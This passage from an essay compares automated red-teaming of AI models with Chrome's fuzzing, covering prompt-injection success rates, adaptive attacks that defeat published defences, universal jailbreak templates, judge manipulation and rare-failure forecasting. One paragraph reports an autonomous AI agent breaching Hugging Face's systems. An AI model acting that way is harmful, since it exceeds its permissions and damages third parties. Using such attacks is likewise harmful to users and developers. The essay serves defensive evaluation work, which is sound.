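The judge's error rate can also rise during the search. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that judge models can be manipulated, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. An attacking model that is rewarded whenever the judge raises an alarm may learn to produce harmless outputs that look like failures. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary outputs could then be wrong much more often. Fuzzers have little trouble with this, because when they detect a program writing outside its memory, the error really happened,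 even if no attacker could exploit it.

### Measuring progress

Code coverage can mislead a fuzzing team, but it shows which code the tests have never run. Automated red-teaming of AI models has no agreed equivalent. A language model runs much the same code whether it is writing a poem or leaking a password, so counting the lines executed shows almost nothing about which behaviours the tests have explored.

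Developers usually report an attack success rate instead. The rate depends on who attacks, how many tries they get, and which scenarios they face. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust of the 13 models. Attackers succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against it, but at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent. When the researchers later tried a set of attacks that had each beaten at least one of the models, 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5.

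Comparing developers is even harder. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares the two companies' published results and notes that the companies used different metrics and attack methods.

A perfect score in red-teaming does not rule out successful attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report issued with the model, describes large gains in resistance to prompt injection over Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate of attacks succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5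 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5.

Another measure of progress is whether new failures become harder to find. In the public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. This suggests that many failures remain to be found, but participants may have been reusing the same attack with small changes. For two models, successes began to rise faster when people discovered a template that worked in many scenarios.

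### Merging duplicates

ClusterFuzz identifies duplicate crashes by comparing the functions that were running when the program stopped. A language model's failure leaves no such record. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text exactly matched another attack on the same model in the same scenario, so attacks that differed by one character counted separately.

They then looked for near-duplicates among the successful attacks. They converted each attack's text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, linked any two attacks with very similar lists, and treated each set of linked attacks as a group. The largest group contained 63 attacks based on one template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This group could count as 63 failures by attack, 21 by scenario or one by template.

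In software, developers can often tell whether crashes come from the same bug by fixing the code, because crashes that stop after a single change usually share a cause. Retraining changes a model throughout, so two attacks can stop working at the same time for unrelated reasons. AI red-teaming therefore has no direct equivalent of Chrome's bug counts, and a developer could multiply its total of "failures found" just by counting similar attacks separately.

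### Repairing the failure

A programmer can fix a buffer overflow for every input by adding the missing length check. When an AI model fails, developers usually have to retrain it, filter its inputs and outputs, or add instructions, all of which tend to make the failure less likely without ruling it out.

Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers let the automated attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time in a calendar scenario, compared with 100 per cent against Gemini 2.0. In an email scenario, its success rate fell more, from 99.8 to 53.6 per cent. The researchers write that without the adapted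 attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Retraining can, however, improve how a model handles cases it was not trained on, whereas a code change rarely fixes similar mistakes elsewhere in the program. The 1,799 prompts used tools that were absent from the retraining data, so the model had learned something more general than how to handle particular tools. OpenAI reports a similar improvement against a new class of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red.

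OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, meaning those that arrive in the user's own messages. But the model had trained against GPT-Red. An attacker using different methods might succeed more often, just as a new fuzz target can find bugs in a library that existing targets have tested for years.

A filter is quicker to change because the model itself stays the same. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for that model, describes classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Filters have weaknesses too. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including filters, retrained models and protective instructions, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although success rates near zero had originally been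 reported for the majority. The researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, so these figures measure what a determined attacker could achieve rather than how often ordinary attacks succeed.

Combining defences can work better than using any one alone. An attack that succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.2 per cent of the time when Shi and colleagues added a warning to the model's instructions. Chrome's sandbox serves a similar purpose by limiting the damage from undiscovered bugs.

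### Checking the repair

ClusterFuzz can check a fix by rerunning the crashing file because most crashes are repeatable. Language model failures are often hard to repeat because the models' output is usually partly random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, the repeat success rate was only somewhere above 50 per cent.

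If an attack fails when it is rerun once, that is weak evidence that the model has been fixed. An attack that works half the time has a 50 per cent chance of failing once even if nobody has changed the model. It has only about a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures would be good evidence of some improvement. But an attack that still works 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. The developer needs to decide in advance how often the attack may still succeed and run enough tests to measure that rate.

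Saved attacks, like ClusterFuzz's saved crash files, are still useful for catching old failures that return, but the Gemini results show that they can't replace a new search. Most of Chrome's code stays the same from one version to the next, so earlier test results are still partly useful, but retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, so more of the testing has to be repeated. This favours automation, and Shi and colleagues give the pace of model development as one reason they could not rely on manual testing.

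### Rare failures at large scale

Suppose a model fails once in every ten million queries. The probability of seeing at least one failure in a million tests is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The developer would probably see no failures. Over a billion uses, however, the same model would be expected to fail 100 times. The developer would need to run about 30 million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure in advance.

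Fuzzing has the same problem with rare inputs, but each test takes very little compute and is often just a call to a single function. Testing an AI agent can involve a long conversation, several tool calls and a judge model.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, but a good attacker concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause failures. If those inputs were a thousand times as likely to cause the failure as ordinary ones, a million tests would produce about 100 examples. They would produce none if the failure required a situation missing from all the scenarios.

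Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to estimate the risk before seeing a failure. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives a forbidden response, even if it almost always refuses. They then look at how this probability grows among the most dangerous queries as the sample gets larger. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, they find that for large $n$

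$$-\log(-\log Q(n)) \approx \alpha \log n + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds with probability $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no forbidden responses could still expect 100,000 user queries to include one that produces a forbidden response about once in 60 tries.

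Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. It also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers who study a model and change their approach break that assumption, so the forecasts are more useful for estimating the risk from ordinary use than from determined attackers.

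### Do people or machines find more?

People found the first successful prompt injections against Gemini in Google DeepMind's own tests, and automation came later. Several studies have since compared human and automated red-teaming directly, with very different results.

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to break AI systems in 30 security challenges. The challenges were on Crucible, a website run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with a competition that had over 500 participants. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people attacking GPT-5.1 in a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

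| Comparison | What counts as success | Automated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues, April 2025 | A user eventually solves a challenge | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | An attack beats a defence in a selected set of cases | 69% | 100% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | An attack works in a scenario | 84% | 13% |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of automation. On Crucible, users chose whether to automate, and only about 5 per cent of attempts at a challenge involved any automation. People who write programs to attack a model are probably more skilled and more persistent than those who type a few prompts. The sorting of sessions strengthens this bias, because it initially labelled those with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with over 1,000 as automated. More than half of the cases in the automated group also included work by hand. For some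 challenges that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were faster when they succeeded.

The 100 per cent success rate for humans in Nasr and colleagues' study combines the results of everyone who took part. If 500 people worked independently and each had a 1 per cent chance of beating a defence, at least one would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The figure fairly measures what a crowd can do, which is what a developer faces, but a typical expert would have done worse.

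OpenAI's comparison has the opposite bias. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that type, and let it test its attacks repeatedly. The human figure appears to come from the original competition, where participants divided their time among 13 models with hidden names, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds. Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5, without special training and with only one attack per scenario, roughly matched the humans, which suggests that the human result was not very hard to match. Still, the gap of 84 to 13 per cent is large, and this comparison is the newest of the three.

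Success rates also don't measure how much the two groups' finds overlap, which matters most for the comparison with Chrome. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company's automated attacker found strategies that had appeared in neither its human red-teaming nor outside reports. OpenAI used these finds to retrain the agent in its Atlas browser and sent the new version to all users. The new strategies show that automation added something. OpenAI would also have to report how many strategies people found that the machine had missed to show that people had become unnecessary.

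### Outsiders after internal testing

Public challenges give some evidence of what outsiders can still find. Anthropic tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers filters in an invited bug bounty. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, the company held a public challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people held over 300,000 chats in about a week. Four teams earned $55,000 in total, and one passed every level with a single "universal" jailbreak.

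Anthropic has continued to use outside testers. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme that ended in May 2025 and a successor that began testing the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 the same month. Like Chrome's bounty, these programmes influence what people look for. A researcher who can earn thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak has less reason to look for cases where a model gives poor advice to lonely teenagers.

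Some failures are discovered because they harm someone. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected a breach of its systems by an autonomous agent. Scientific American reports that OpenAI investigated and found that its own agent was responsible. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. GPT-Red tests how models respond to attempts to manipulate them, so good results give little assurance about what an agent will do when nobody is manipulating it.

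### Three views of the Chrome comparison

The share of Chrome bugs caught before release rose as ClusterFuzz grew, which is an argument for more automated red-teaming. The argument is at least as strong for prompt injections, because a program can often recognise the failure and each new model version needs testing from the start. GPT-Red's results also suggest that an automated attacker can improve along with the models it tests. The argument is weaker for harms that only a judge model can assess, because more tests also produce more false alarms.

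Chrome's history also supports the view that developers will keep needing outsiders. Outside reports more than doubled while internal fuzzing grew, and many of the missed bugs were in places Google hadn't thought to test. AI developers choose their own test scenarios and can have the same blind spots. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier public competition, reports attack success rates near 100 per cent across a range of models and uses. Outsiders could therefore break the models, but the developers' own tools might have done so too. If tools like GPT-Red keep improving, the most useful outsiders may be other companies with strong models, as they were for Chrome's critical bugs in the autumn of 2026.

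A sceptic could argue that fuzzing and red-teaming are too different for either lesson to apply. Nasr and colleagues argue that attacks on AI defences resemble most other work in computer security, where human ingenuity matters more than algorithms. They treat fuzzing as an exception because it is "a rather simple search problem". Much of the comparison above supports the sceptic's view, since AI models have no equivalent of code coverage, no reliable way to count distinct failures, and no repairs that hold for every input.

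GPT-Red weakens the argument about human ingenuity, though, and the differences between fuzzing and red-teaming affect some lessons more than others. Chrome's numbers depend on bugs that people can count and fix, so they are a poor guide to what share of an AI model's failures testing will catch. Untested situations are a problem whenever the people who build a system also decide where to look for its faults, whether or not those faults can be counted and fixed.

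### The figures that are missing

No AI developer appears to publish the three counts needed to repeat the Chrome calculations for a model: failures found before release, failures found internally afterwards, and failures reported by outsiders.

Some of the information needed to estimate the share of AI model flaws caught before release is already published. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has separate sections on a live bug bounty and on reports from pilot use, and the card for Claude Sonnet 5 adds one on monitoring of internal use. But developers publish a system card when they release a model, so it can't include flaws found later. They would have to update the figures, perhaps every quarter.

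Anthropic already has a public dashboard that tracks bugs its models find in other people's software. As of 2 November 2026, it listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, including some without outside review, and the maintainers had patched 629. A dashboard for failures of Anthropic's own models could track the same stages, so that readers could see how many remain unchecked or unfixed.

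Outsiders' reports would also need to be collected in one place. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a news page from a Georgetown University research centre, mentions the launch of FLARE-AI, a centralised, crowdsourced platform meant to improve transparency and accountability. If widely used, it could provide a count of outside reports that doesn't depend on developers.

For each model version, a developer would need to publish:

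- the number of distinct, confirmed failures in each of the three groups, by severity
- the date of the first report and the earliest model version affected
- the rule for merging duplicates, and how often an attack must work to count as a failure
- the number of tests run and the number of outside reports rejected.

The share of successful attacks found before release can depend on whether a developer counts prompts or types of attack. In an invented example, a developer finds 900 successful prompts of 20 types before release, and its staff and outsiders find another 100 prompts of 20 other types afterwards. The share found before release is 90 per cent if the developer counts prompts and 50 per cent if it counts types.

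The earliest affected version matters because new models often share the weaknesses of old ones. If 8 of the 20 types found before release also work on the previous model, which millions of people already use, then only 12 of the 40 known types, or 30 per cent, were caught before they reached any users.
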